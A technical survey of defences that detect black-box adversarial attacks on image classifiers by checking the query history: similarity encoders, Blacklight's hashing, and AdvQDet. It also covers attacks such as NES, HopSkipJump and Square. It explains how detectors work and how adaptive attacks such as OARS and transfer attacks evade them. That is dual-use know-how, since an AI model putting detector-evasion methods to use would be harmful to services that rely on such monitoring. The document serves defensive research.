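# Detecting black-box attacks on classifiers from their query history, and the attacks that evade detection

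## How an attacker finds an adversarial example by querying a model

Stateful detection is a family of defences for machine-learning classifiers that answer queries over a network. The operator records the inputs users send and checks each new input against that record. A run of nearly identical inputs suggests that someone is probing the model for weak points, because common attacks send hundreds or thousands of slightly altered versions of one image. The first detector of this kind dates from 2019, and researchers have since built several successors and found ways to evade them. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label such as "dog" or "stop sign".

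The attacker wants an adversarial example, which is an input that the model misclassifies after a change so slight that a person would still describe the input the same way. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes a network that recognises a tiger cat in a photograph but labels it a bus after a small change to the pixel values. Any wrong label is enough in an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack is harder because the model must return one particular wrong label.

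### How small a change has to be

Putting a number on "slightly" requires a distance measure. A computer stores an image as a list of values. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection, are 32 pixels wide and 32 high with three colour channels, which makes 3,072 values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Most papers use one of two measures. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

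The choice between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distance can change which of two edits to an image counts as larger. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by adding 0.05 to each of its 3,072 values gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.05 and an ℓ2 distance of 0.05 × √3,072, or 2.77, as *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) also calculates. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 by both measures, so this edit is smaller than the first by ℓ2 but twenty times larger by ℓ∞.

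The perturbation budget ε is the largest distance allowed between the original image x and the final adversarial example x′. An attack succeeds when the model gives x′ a wrong label (or the target label) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. Work on stateful detection mostly uses ε = 0.05, which under ℓ∞ is about 13 steps on the usual 0–255 brightness scale. The same 0.05 can mean different things, though. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020), for example, normalises the ℓ2 distance by input size before applying the budget.

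### What the attacker can see

An attacker who has the model's weights (the white-box case) can compute the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel value to push the model towards a mistake fastest. A few small steps in that direction are usually enough. A company that sells access to a classifier keeps the weights on its own servers, so the attacker has only black-box access, which means sending inputs and reading the model's answers.

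How an attack works depends heavily on how much information the model returns. Score-based attacks use the probability the model assigns to each class. Hard-label attacks, which many papers call decision-based, use only the name of the top class. Real services can return something in between. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on Google Cloud Vision, which returned confidence scores for a small, varying number of top labels. The scores did not sum to one, but the attack still made the service label a photograph of skiers "dog".

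### Three steps, and NES as a worked example

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) breaks query-based attacks into three steps, though not every attack uses all three. The attacker estimates a gradient by comparing the model's answers at nearby points, then moves the image in the direction found. In many hard-label attacks, the attacker then locates the decision boundary, the surface where the model's output changes from the original label to a different one, usually by a binary search along the line between the current image and the original image.

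Natural evolution strategies (NES), which Ilyas and colleagues adapted from general-purpose optimisation, illustrates the first two. To make the model label image x as y, the attacker draws a pattern u of random noise, with one Gaussian number for each pixel value, and multiplies it by a small factor σ. The attacker then queries the model with x + σu and x − σu. For example, if σ = 0.001 and the model returns probabilities for y of 0.0312 and 0.0308 respectively, the slope along u is (0.0312 − 0.0308) / 0.002 = 0.2, so moving the image along u makes y more likely.

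A single slope says little about a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions. The attacker therefore repeats the measurement with m different patterns and adds the patterns up, each weighted by its own slope:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2\sigma m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[P(y\mid x+\sigma u_i)-P(y\mid x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

The step follows:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x_t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat{g}_t)\big)$$

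Here sign(ĝ) keeps only the sign of each entry of ĝ, η is the step size, and Π clips each pixel value to within ε of its value in the original image. The attacker then repeats the round from the new point.

Ilyas and colleagues ran this attack against Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used σ = 0.001, a step size of 0.01, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and 50 probes per gradient (25 mirrored pairs). The attack reached its target label on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 rounds of 50. Measuring the slope for each pixel value separately would take 536,406 queries for a single gradient.

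An attack needs many more queries when the classifier returns only a label, without scores. The attacker must start from an image that already has the target label and work back towards the original. To estimate the missing probability, the attacker queries 50 noisy copies of each probe and counts how often the classifier returns the target label. The median number of queries rose to 2.7 million, and the success rate fell to 90%.

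### Four other attacks

The other attacks that matter for the detection literature differ mainly in which steps they keep.

The Boundary Attack, by Brendel and colleagues, needs only hard labels. It starts from an image that the model already labels differently from the original, which can be noise, and moves it towards the original in steps. It first takes a random sideways step, which keeps the distance to the original about the same, and then a small step towards the original. It keeps each step only if the label is still wrong, and adjusts the step sizes so that about half of the sideways steps are kept.

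*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) replaces the Boundary Attack's random walk with a gradient estimate that uses only the model's predicted labels. To make the estimate, the attack finds a point on the decision boundary by binary search and sends the model 100 or more noisy copies of it. It then adds the noise patterns that kept the wrong label and subtracts the rest. After 1,000 queries per image against a CIFAR-10 model, the median ℓ2 distance from the original image was 0.56, an average change of under 3/255 per pixel value, compared with 2.78 for the Boundary Attack.

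*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses the model's scores without estimating a gradient. It covers the image with faint vertical stripes, then shifts the colour of randomly placed squares up or down by the full budget, keeping a change only if it lowers the correct label's score relative to the highest-scoring other label. On an ImageNet model with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, successful untargeted attacks took a median of 11 queries and a mean of 73.

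*SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) applies random search to the hard-label case. Starting from a point on the boundary, it picks a random direction and tries points on a circle whose diameter runs from that point to the original, so every candidate is closer to the original than the starting point is. When a candidate keeps the wrong label, a binary search along the arc finds how far the attack can move toward the original before the label changes.

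| Attack | Answer it needs | Estimates a gradient | Takes a step | Locates the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | scores (costly variant for labels) | yes | yes | no |
| Square | scores | no | yes | no |
| HopSkipJump | label only | yes | yes | yes |
| SurFree | label only | no | yes | yes |
| Boundary | label only | no | yes | yes |

Newer attacks have continued to reduce the number of queries needed. *ADBA* (2024), a later hard-label attack, uses fewer queries to search for the boundary. It tries two directions at the same distance, and if only one of them fools the model, it keeps that direction without locating the boundary exactly.

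### Where the near-duplicates come from

Gradient estimation produces the most closely spaced queries. In the NES experiment, each probe changed a typical pixel value by 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step, and the attacker sent 50 probes around every point. HopSkipJump divides the current distance from the original image by the number of pixel values and uses the result as the size of its noise. For a CIFAR-10 image at distance 1, each noisy copy is about 0.0003 from the boundary point.

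The attacker has to keep the probes close together, because a gradient describes the model only near a given point. Chen and colleagues prove that in HopSkipJump, the possible error in the estimated direction grows with the square of the noise size and the square of the number of pixel values. A more precise estimate therefore requires more similar queries, and a detector can look for that similarity.

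The other two steps also produce near-duplicates. Attackers make smaller moves as they close in. A binary search halves the distance between candidates with each query, so after ten queries it is about a thousandth of the original distance. Li and colleagues measured three attacks on ImageNet and found that consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together, by ℓ2 distance, than random pairs of ordinary images. Random pairs make the difference look larger than it would in real traffic, where users sometimes send the same scene twice, but the difference is still large.

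Random-search attacks leave less evidence in the query history. Every query in Square Attack is itself a candidate adversarial example, and none is used only to explore the area around an image. The changes between queries are also larger. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, the first squares are 50 pixels wide, and repainting one can move the image by up to 8.7 in ℓ2 distance, whereas an NES probe with σ = 0.001 would be about 0.39 from its centre. However, an attack that always stays within the perturbation budget ε, as Square Attack does, can never send two images that differ by more than 2ε in any value, and each new square leaves about 95% or more of the image unchanged.

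The experimental evidence on how much this helps is less clear than the principle. Feng and colleagues ran the attacks on CIFAR-10 against the 2019 encoder detector, which bans an account when it finds a match, and counted the accounts each attack used: 21 for HopSkipJump, 18 for NES, 14 for Boundary, 3 for SurFree and 2 for Square. But that detector needs about 50 stored queries before it can flag anything, and the account counts are close to the query totals divided by 50. The counts therefore show that random-search attacks use few queries, but they are little evidence of whether the individual queries look less alike. NES and HopSkipJump were also run as targeted attacks, which are harder than untargeted ones.

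Attacks that don't estimate gradients can also be detected. Blacklight, Li and colleagues' detector based on image hashes, flagged at least 99.6% of the queries from ECO, a score-based attack of this kind. It flagged 62% to 95% of the queries from the Boundary Attack, depending on the dataset.

When the unmodified Square attack evades detection, it does so by finishing early. Feng and colleagues let each attack run until the detector first matched a query. Against PIHA, another image-hashing detector, Square succeeded on 23% to 29% of images in about three queries. It never succeeded against Blacklight. On one set of face photographs, NES succeeded against PIHA on 39% of images, compared with 23% for Square, using thousands of queries that PIHA failed to match.

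### From "is this input adversarial?" to "is someone building one?"

Defences before 2019 generally handled one input at a time. Some tried to make the model give the right label despite tampering, and others looked for signs of tampering in the image itself. Attackers broke most of them. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed examining the sequence of queries instead, to try to distinguish queries that build an adversarial example from those of ordinary use. Another paper from the same year, by Chen and colleagues, mentioned in passing that a service might treat a burst of similar queries as fraud, and gave this as a reason to want efficient attacks.

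A defender has a better chance of detecting an attack from its query history than from the finished adversarial example. The example may look harmless, but the attacker had to send the model thousands of trial inputs to find it, and each one gives the defender another chance to notice. This approach works only when the attacker has black-box access, because someone who has the weights can do the whole search offline, where the operator can't observe it.

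In this threat model, the attacker has no access to the model's weights but can submit any input and receive scores or a label. The attacker may know that a detector is in place and design the attack to evade it, which is called an adaptive attack. The defender sees every query and has a large but finite memory.

Researchers disagree about how hard it is for an attacker to get accounts. Chen, Carlini and Wagner assume that each account requires something like a valid credit card or phone number. They therefore ban an account when they detect an attack, and score the defence by how many detections an attack triggers before it succeeds. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker has plenty of Sybil accounts (many accounts under one person's control) and can send millions of queries. Banning one account does little to stop such an attacker, so the more important measure is detection coverage,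 the share of the attack's queries that the detector flags. The two assumptions lead to different detectors, and one that scores well under the first assumption can score poorly under the second.

### The parts of a stateful detector

Every detector of this kind has the same five parts, which Feng and colleagues set out with slightly different names.

A query first passes through a feature extractor, a function that turns the image into a more compact form for comparison. The extractor may be a similarity encoder, a neural network trained to map images that look alike to nearby vectors. It may instead compute a fingerprint, a small set of hash values that changes little when the image changes little. Raw pixels would be a poor choice because they take up a lot of storage, and rotating an image slightly can produce a large ℓ2 distance from the original.

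The detector then checks its query store, which holds past queries in that compact form. The operator can keep a separate store for each account or share one across all accounts. With separate stores, an attacker who spreads queries over many accounts leaves only part of the evidence in each one. A store cannot grow indefinitely, so the operator eventually has to clear old entries.

A similarity rule measures how close the new query is to the stored queries. It can use the distance to the single nearest stored query or the average distance to the nearest 50. Averaging reduces the effect of one accidental resemblance, but it lets the attacker make dozens of queries before the detector can react.

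If that distance is below the threshold, the detector declares a match. A higher threshold catches attackers who keep their queries further apart, but it also raises the false positive rate, which is the share of ordinary queries that the detector flags.

Finally, if the query matches a stored one, the operator can ban the account, refuse to answer, or return a misleading answer. Otherwise, the classifier answers normally. The system stores the query either way. NES is easy to detect this way because its second probe around any point is very close to the first. But an attacker can learn from a refusal that two queries were too close, and the OARS attacks of Feng and colleagues exploit this.

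### Attacks that leave no trail

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains their own model for the same task, called a surrogate. They run a white-box attack on the surrogate and send the finished image to the target. This can work because adversarial examples made for one model often fool another, even one trained on different data. The operator receives only one query, which need not resemble anything in the store, and Chen, Carlini and Wagner state that their approach cannot detect such attacks.

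Query-based attacks have remained in use because they are reliable. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier transfer attack on the commercial classifier Clarifai in which only 18% of the targeted examples transferred. Surrogates have improved since then. *A Generative Approach to Surrogate-based Black-box Attacks* (2024) trains a generative model as the surrogate and produces its adversarial example in one attempt, with higher success rates than earlier surrogate methods.

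Some attackers first query the target to label the surrogate's training set. The detector stores these queries, but they can be pictures of many different things, so a detector that looks for near-copies may not match them. The usual defence against surrogate attacks is instead to train the classifier on adversarial examples made from several other models. Chen, Carlini and Wagner propose running this kind of defence alongside their detector, as do Li and colleagues.

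## Comparing queries with a trained similarity encoder

The first stateful detector compares queries with a neural network trained to recognise when two pictures look alike. Chen, Carlini and Wagner designed it as a monitor that sits on top of an existing classifier and keeps a separate query store for each account. Each new query goes through four steps:

1. The similarity encoder turns the image into a vector of 256 numbers.
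2. The detector measures the ℓ2 distance from this vector to the vector of every earlier query in the account's store, and picks out the k = 50 nearest.
3. It averages those 50 distances.
4. If the average is below a threshold δ, the detector declares a match. The operator bans the account, and the detector clears its store.

The operator can also delay the ban by a random number of queries so that the attacker can't tell which query caused it.

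Because the detector averages 50 distances, one close match is not enough to flag a query. Suppose the threshold δ is 1.44, the value Feng and colleagues used when they re-ran this detector, and unrelated pictures lie about 3 apart. If a user sends the same photograph twice, one distance is 0 and the other 49 are 3, so the average is 2.94. The average would fall below 1.44 only with at least 27 near-copies (23 × 3 / 50 = 1.38).

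### Why the detector does not compare pixels

Chen, Carlini and Wagner decided against comparing raw images by ℓ2 distance, mainly because a slight edit can make that distance large. For example, shifting a picture of thin black and white stripes sideways by the width of one stripe turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The ℓ2 distance between the two pictures is then about as large as it can be, although they look the same to a person.

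Keeping full copies of users' images would also create a privacy risk. The encoder reduces each CIFAR-10 image to 256 values for storage, a twelfth of the number in the original image.

### Training the encoder

Chen, Carlini and Wagner started with a small image classifier that reached 76% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They replaced its last layer with one that outputs 256 numbers, then continued training on pairs of images. In a positive pair, one image is an edited copy of the other. The edit is one of eight, chosen at random: a shift, a rotation, a crop, a change of brightness, a change of contrast, a rescaling of all pixel values, or one of two kinds of random noise. A negative pair is two different training images.

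Training minimises a contrastive loss, which is small when the encoder places positive pairs close together and negative pairs far apart:

$$L = \lVert e_i - e_p \rVert_2^2 + \max\big(0,\; m^2 - \lVert e_j - e_n \rVert_2^2\big)$$

Here e_i and e_p are the encodings of a positive pair, and e_j and e_n are those of a negative pair. The margin m is the distance beyond which the loss no longer pushes the encodings of different pictures apart. With m = √10 (about 3.16), two different pictures whose encodings are 2 apart add 10 − 4 = 6 to the loss, and two whose encodings are 4 apart add nothing. Without the negative pairs, the network could reduce the loss to zero by giving every image the same encoding.

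The encoder learns to ignore the eight edits used in training, but it may not ignore others. When Chen, Carlini and Wagner tested attackers who disguise their queries, most of the disguises came from those same eight edits, so the results provide limited evidence about other disguises.

### Choosing the threshold and the number of neighbours

Chen, Carlini and Wagner set the threshold δ so that if all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images arrived as queries in random order, the detector would flag 0.1% of them, or 50 images. They acknowledge that a real service may need a lower false-positive rate. The training set is also an easy test, because a real user might upload ten photos of the same dog, which the detector could mistake for an attack.

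A larger k allows a higher δ at the same false positive rate, because an ordinary picture's fiftieth-nearest neighbour is further away than its nearest one. A higher δ forces the attacker to spread the queries out more. But a larger k also takes more computation, and the detector can't detect an attack until it has stored k queries. In the CIFAR-10 measurements, δ rose steeply up to about k = 50 and only slowly after that, so k was set to 50.

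### One detection in every 51 queries

Chen, Carlini and Wagner first tested the detector on two attacks that were not designed to evade it. Both attacks were targeted, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, and the classifier returned only labels. The attacks continued after each detection, as if the attacker had opened a new account, and succeeded every time. The number of detections therefore represents the number of accounts the attacker would lose.

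| Attack | Average queries | Queries ÷ 51 | Average detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 325,200 | 6,376 | 6,377 |
| Boundary | 14,720 | 289 | 288 |

The last two columns agree because the detector flagged queries from these two attacks almost as often as its rule allows. The detector empties its store after each match and needs 50 stored queries before it can compare another, so it can flag at most one query in every 51.

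The number of detections therefore mainly measures how long the attack ran. An attack that needs half as many queries loses half as many accounts. An attacker who knows the rule can also avoid detection by abandoning each account after 50 queries. The Boundary Attack would then need 295 accounts, compared with 289 for an attacker who waits for each ban.

These tests also provide little evidence about the encoder, because the detector would have caught the unmodified attack with or without it. With its default settings, label-only NES surrounds each point with probes at an average ℓ2 distance of about 0.032 in raw pixels. Chen, Carlini and Wagner also built a version of the detector that compares pixels, and its threshold was 5.069, more than 150 times larger. The encoder made a difference only when attackers edited their queries heavily. On those queries, the detector with the encoder fired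 roughly four to eight times as often as the pixel version.

A test with a different encoder and larger images showed the same limit on detections. *Geometrically Adaptive Dictionary Attack on Face Recognition* (2021) applied the 50-neighbour rule to photographs of faces, replacing the CIFAR-10 encoder with LPIPS, an existing measure of perceptual similarity. The attacks tried to stop a system from recognising a person, using up to 10,000 queries each. At 50 queries per detection, an attack could be detected at most about 200 times. Most attacks came close to that number, so the detector was catching them as soon as it had enough queries.

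### The criticism that it flags under 2% of queries

Li and colleagues compared the 2019 detector with their own detector, Blacklight, on CIFAR-10. The 2019 detector flagged between 1.0% and 1.8% of the queries in an attack, and Blacklight flagged between 69% and 99.6%. However, the 2019 rule can flag at most one query in 51, or 1.96%, so a score of 1.8% is over nine-tenths of the maximum.

Li and colleagues blame the detector's low coverage on the clearing of its store. If the detector had instead kept one store for the whole Boundary Attack and flagged every query from the 51st onwards, its coverage would have been 99.7%. They think the 2019 design needs to clear the store because its search is slow, with the time to check a query growing in proportion to the number of stored queries. Clearing also makes sense because a banned attacker who returns with a new account starts with an empty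 store anyway.

The ceiling doesn't explain all of the low scores. Coverage of the Boundary Attack was 1.0%, about half the ceiling, although the same attack triggered the detector at nearly every opportunity in the original experiment. Chen, Carlini and Wagner ran the attack with an ℓ∞ budget, while Li and colleagues used an ℓ2 budget. Blacklight also flagged a smaller share of queries from the Boundary Attack than from any other attack, so the queries in Li and colleagues' version were probably further apart.

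The criticism still matters in practice. The classifier answered at least 98% of the attacker's queries, and attackers who continued after each detection succeeded in 78% to 100% of attempts. This failure is serious if new accounts are cheap, but much less so if they are expensive.

### Keeping the encoder secret

The 2019 design depends on keeping the encoder secret from attackers, who can then learn about it only by getting accounts banned. An attacker with a copy could search offline for edits that change an image's encoding a lot without changing its label.

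Chen, Carlini and Wagner estimated how slow that would be. The simplest test is to send 50 queries, then one more, and see whether the account is banned, which yields one yes-or-no answer per account. A better plan is to follow the first 50 queries with others that each have about a 1 in 18 chance of causing a ban, and note which one does. That takes about 68 queries per account and yields about 5.6 bits of information. They expected an attacker to need thousands of accounts to learn enough to copy the encoder. An attacker who only wants to know how far apart to keep the queries needs far less information.

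The design is meant for services that return only a label, and Chen, Carlini and Wagner describe in an appendix how a score-based version of NES can evade it. The encoder is also specific to CIFAR-10, and Li and colleagues could not run their comparison on any other dataset because no other encoder was available. *Source code for mindarmour.detectors.black.similarity_detector*, from MindSpore's public software library, cites the 2019 paper and implements a detector that rejects queries very similar to earlier ones.

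### AdvQDet: a general-purpose encoder and a single match

A detector that waits for 51 queries is too slow for newer attacks. *AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that Square Attack needed an average of only 17 queries to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 model. The AdvQDet detector can flag an attack on the second query because it needs only one close match. It also shares its query store across all users, so opening new accounts doesn't help the attacker. Hash-based detectors already had both features, and AdvQDet combines them with a trained encoder.

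The encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP was trained on a far wider range of images than CIFAR-10 contains, which makes it a better starting point for a detector that has to work on many kinds of picture. Its image encoder cuts a picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. Wang and colleagues add 20 extra tokens to every image and adjust those tokens during training. This technique, called prompt tuning, takes much less computation than retraining the whole encoder.

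Wang and colleagues train the encoder on ImageNet. They make two randomly edited views of each photograph, following SimCLR, an earlier method for training image encoders without labels. They then make an adversarial version of each view with PGD, a standard white-box attack that takes repeated small gradient steps. The attack takes five steps and may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The encoder has to recognise the two edited views as the same picture, and do the same for the two adversarial versions. The words "adversarial contrastive" in the method's name, adversarial contrastive prompt tuning, refer to this task.

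The loss for a pair of views i and j is

$$\ell(i,j) = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(e_i,e_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(e_i,e_k)/\tau\big)}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The sum runs over the views in the training batch, which holds 1,024 photographs, and the constant τ controls how heavily the loss weighs the closest ones. The loss is small when view i is much more similar to its partner than to views of other photographs. The 2019 loss stops separating two different pictures once they are √10 apart, but this one has no such cut-off. The total loss gives equal weight to the edited pair and the adversarial pair.

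AdvQDet turns each query into a vector of 512 numbers and compares it with every stored vector. It declares a match if any similarity exceeds 0.95 for small images (CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs) or 0.9 for larger ones. These thresholds correspond to angles of about 18 and 26 degrees between the vectors. Wang and colleagues suggest answering a matched query with the stored answer to the earlier query, so that the attacker learns nothing new.

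A shared store has to hold far more queries than a store for one account. Wang and colleagues calculate that 100 queries from each of a million users would take 95 GB at 16-bit precision. They also consider the search time manageable. It was 2.63 milliseconds on one graphics card, but that test used a store of only one million vectors. Comparing a query with all 100 million would take about a quarter of a second at the same speed, though approximate search methods could shorten this.

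### AdvQDet's results on unmodified attacks

Wang and colleagues tested seven attacks on five image datasets, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and up to 100,000 queries per attack. AdvQDet made its first match after 2.66 queries on average, and no attack succeeded. It detected 97% of attacks within three queries and 99% within five, compared with 49% and 50% for Blacklight.

The table gives the ImageNet results for five of the attacks.

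| Attack | Average queries with no defence | First match, Blacklight | First match, AdvQDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 5,777 | 238.2 | 3.0 |
| HopSkipJump | 79,622 | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| NES | 13,277 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Square | 108 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| SurFree | 535 | 9.0 | 2.0 |

The gap between 50% and 99% makes Blacklight look worse than it was. It usually caught HopSkipJump and SurFree a few queries after the five-query cut-off, long before either attack could finish. Across all the tests, only 1% of attacks succeeded against it. Blacklight was much slower to detect the Boundary Attack, taking more than 200 queries on average to find a match on the three collections of larger images.

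The first match also measures detection only at the start of an attack. The tests included QEBA, a variant of HopSkipJump that draws its noise from a smaller space. Blacklight's average first match was the same for both attacks on all five collections, and AdvQDet's differed on only one, by 0.02 queries. Both detectors probably found their first match during the opening steps that the two attacks share, before any gradient estimation. If an attacker continues after the first match, the share of later queries that the detector flags matters more, and Wang and colleagues do not report it.

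A more serious gap is that Wang and colleagues discuss false positives, where the detector flags ordinary users, only in theory. They set their threshold by image size, whereas the 2019 detector's threshold follows from a chosen false positive rate. Their analysis builds on *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023), which derives upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of feature extractors. Wang and colleagues argue that a better encoder makes it easier to catch attacks without flagging ordinary queries, because natural images are spread out and attack queries are clustered. That is plausible for ImageNet, but less so for a service whose users all send pictures of the same few traffic signs.

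### Resistance to OARS and to attacks on the encoder

The stronger claim for AdvQDet is that it withstands OARS, a strategy that uses a detector's refusals to learn how far apart queries must be. Wang and colleagues added OARS to six attacks and ran them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attacks succeeded 37% to 100% of the time against Blacklight and 39% to 100% of the time against PIHA, the other hash-based detector. Every attack failed against AdvQDet, which detected the first match after 2.94 queries on average. OARS works only if queries can be far enough apart to avoid a match but close enough for the answers to be useful, and the attacks apparently found no such spacing against this encoder.

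The comparison also included the 2019 detector, but only on CIFAR-10. OARS attacks succeeded against it 53% to 100% of the time, and its first match almost always came at query 51. However, Wang and colleagues ran it with a threshold of 10, whereas Feng and colleagues used 1.44. If both figures are on the same scale, a threshold of 10 could flag a lot of ordinary traffic, because training stops separating different pictures once they are 3.16 apart.

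Wang and colleagues also considered attackers who know the encoder. CLIP is public, so AdvQDet can't rely on secrecy as fully as the 2019 design does. In one test, the attacker had the original CLIP encoder but not the 20 added tokens. After each query to the target, the attacker took ten white-box steps to make CLIP's encoding of the next image different. In a harder test, the attacker had the tuned encoder, and similarity scores dropped slightly. AdvQDet still found a match within the first five queries in both tests. The white-box attack also took roughly 100 times as many queries to converge. These results are weaker evidence than the OARS experiments because they cover only ImageNet and are presented as similarity scores over the first 50 queries, without success rates.

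*On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* independently confirms part of the OARS result. Ali, Azad and colleagues ran the OARS version of Square Attack against AdvQDet with 700 queries per image, and it never succeeded. AdvQDet missed only the first three queries, which OARS used to work out how many squares to change at once. It detected every later query, so OARS had nothing to adapt to. Ali and colleagues did get past AdvQDet with a different attack, which surrounds the target image with a new border in every query.

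## Comparing queries with hashes

A detector that uses an encoder has to measure how far each new query lies from the stored ones. Hashing replaces that measurement with a lookup. A hash function turns data into a short string of bits, and identical data always produce the same string. A detector can therefore index its store by hash and go straight to any earlier query that shares a hash with the new one. Comparing raw images one at a time would be far too slow for a large service. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet-sized query with a million others on a six-core server.

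An ordinary secure hash such as SHA-3 is useless for finding near-copies, because changing one bit of the input produces a completely different hash. Blacklight therefore rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that tiny changes disappear, and hashes many short pieces of the image separately, so that a local change affects only a few hashes. Programs that detect copied source code or spam already hashed text in pieces, and Li and colleagues adapted the method to images.

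### From an image to 50 hashes

Blacklight begins by quantising the image, which means replacing each pixel value with one of a few levels:

$$Q(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{(x + s) \bmod 255}{q} \right\rfloor$$

Here x is a pixel value on the 0–255 scale and q = 50 is the width of a level. The salt s is a secret random number that the operator draws separately for each position in the image. If the salt at some position is 200, a pixel value of 120 becomes 320, wraps around to 65 and falls in level 1. A value of 121 also falls in level 1, and 160 falls in level 2. Blacklight uses the quantised copy only for detection, and the classifier receives the original image.

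The salt hides the cut points between levels. Without it, an attacker can find the cut points by sending pairs of test queries, then push pixel values just across them. In tests by Li and colleagues on CIFAR-10, this attack succeeded in up to 25% of attempts without the salt and in none with it.

Blacklight then joins the rows of the image end to end and slides a window of w = 20 values along the sequence, one value at a time. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which gives 3,072 − 20 + 1 = 3,053 overlapping windows. Blacklight adds a second secret salt and hashes each window with SHA-3.

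Storing 3,053 hashes for every query would take too much space, so Blacklight sorts them as numbers and keeps the 50 highest as the query's fingerprint. SHA-3's output looks random, so this works like a random draw, but the same window always gets the same hash. Two near-identical images therefore keep mostly the same windows. If Blacklight drew 50 new windows at random for each image, even two exact copies would share fewer than one hash on average. An attacker without the salt cannot predict which windows the fingerprint will include.

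A new query matches if it shares more than T = 25 hashes with any one stored fingerprint. Blacklight keeps one store for all accounts and does not answer queries that match.

Li and colleagues used the same settings for every image collection except for the window size. They widened the window to 50 values for ImageNet, because its images are large, and for MNIST, because its images show handwritten digits on a black background. A short window in the background contains only black pixels, so it would produce the same hash for many different digits.

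The width of the levels, q, mattered most. Detection coverage rose quickly as Li and colleagues increased q from 1 (no rounding) to 50. Above 50 it plateaued for every attack except the Boundary Attack, and near 100 the detector began to flag ordinary images noticeably more often.

### How large a change breaks a match

Blacklight is much more robust to changes in one part of an image than to changes scattered all over it. Each pixel value belongs to at most 20 windows, so moving one value to a different level changes at most 20 of the 3,053 hashes, or 0.7%. But an attacker can alter every hash by changing one value in every 20, which is only 153 values, or 5% of the total.

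Rounding removes most very small, scattered changes. An NES probe with σ = 0.001 moves a pixel value by about 0.2 on the 0–255 scale. The salt makes a value equally likely to start anywhere between two cut points, so the chance that this move crosses one is about 0.5%. A window keeps its hash only if none of its 20 values crosses a cut point, which is the case for about 91% of windows.

This tolerance covers only small changes. Moving every value up or down by 1.5 brightness steps changes about half of the windows, and moving every value by the usual ℓ∞ budget of about 13 steps changes more than 99% of them. Two images can therefore lie within the perturbation budget of the same photograph and have almost no hashes in common. Blacklight can match only queries that are much closer together than the budget requires.

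### The probability of a match

The 2020 version of the paper includes a formal analysis of how the chance of a match depends on the number of hashes that differ. Suppose each image has N hashes, of which D are different in the other image, and Blacklight keeps S of them as the fingerprint. Li and colleagues prove that the probability of a match is at most

$$Q^{+}(D) = \sum_{k=T+1}^{\min(S,\,N-D)} \frac{\binom{N-D}{k}\binom{D}{S-k}}{\binom{N}{S}}$$

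The fraction is the chance that a random draw of S hashes contains exactly k of the N − D hashes that the two images share. Summing it over all k above T gives the chance of drawing enough shared hashes for a match. This is an upper bound because it treats every shared hash in one fingerprint as also being in the other, although the second image's new hashes can push some of them out of its top 50.

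With the CIFAR-10 settings (N = 3,053, S = 50 and T = 25), the formula gives these values:

| Share of hashes that differ | D | Upper bound on match probability |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 916 | 99.8% |
| 40% | 1,221 | 90% |
| 50% | 1,527 | 44% |
| 60% | 1,832 | 6% |
| 70% | 2,137 | under 0.1% |

The steep drop makes the detector selective. Unrelated photographs share very few windows, so they should almost never match. But a query compared with a million stored fingerprints has a million chances to match by accident, so the probability for each pair must be very small. When 90% of the hashes differ, the bound for one pair is less than one in a trillion, so the chance of any match among a million such pairs is less than one in a million.

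An upper bound limits false alarms but cannot guarantee that the detector will catch an attack. Li and colleagues also derived a lower bound and found that measured match rates on CIFAR-10 followed the upper bound closely. Both bounds take D as given, so although the analysis shows that Blacklight will catch queries that differ in few hashes, experiments are needed to find out whether an attack sends such queries.

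### Looking up a fingerprint

Blacklight keeps an index that lists, for each hash, the stored queries that contain it. When a new query arrives, the detector looks up the query's 50 hashes and counts how often each earlier query appears in the results. If any earlier query appears at least 26 times, the new query matches it. Most hashes belong to few stored queries, so the lookup usually takes about the same time however large the store grows. A hash that occurs in thousands of stored queries would take longer to count.

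Li and colleagues found that Blacklight took 4 to 8 milliseconds to check a CIFAR-10 query on a desktop processor with a million fingerprints in the store. The classifier took 50 milliseconds on a graphics card. Computing the hashes accounted for 99% of Blacklight's time, and moving that work to a graphics card cut the total to 0.4 milliseconds for CIFAR-10 and 20 milliseconds for ImageNet. The 2019 encoder detector took 12 seconds per query on the same desktop processor when searching a single store of a million queries.

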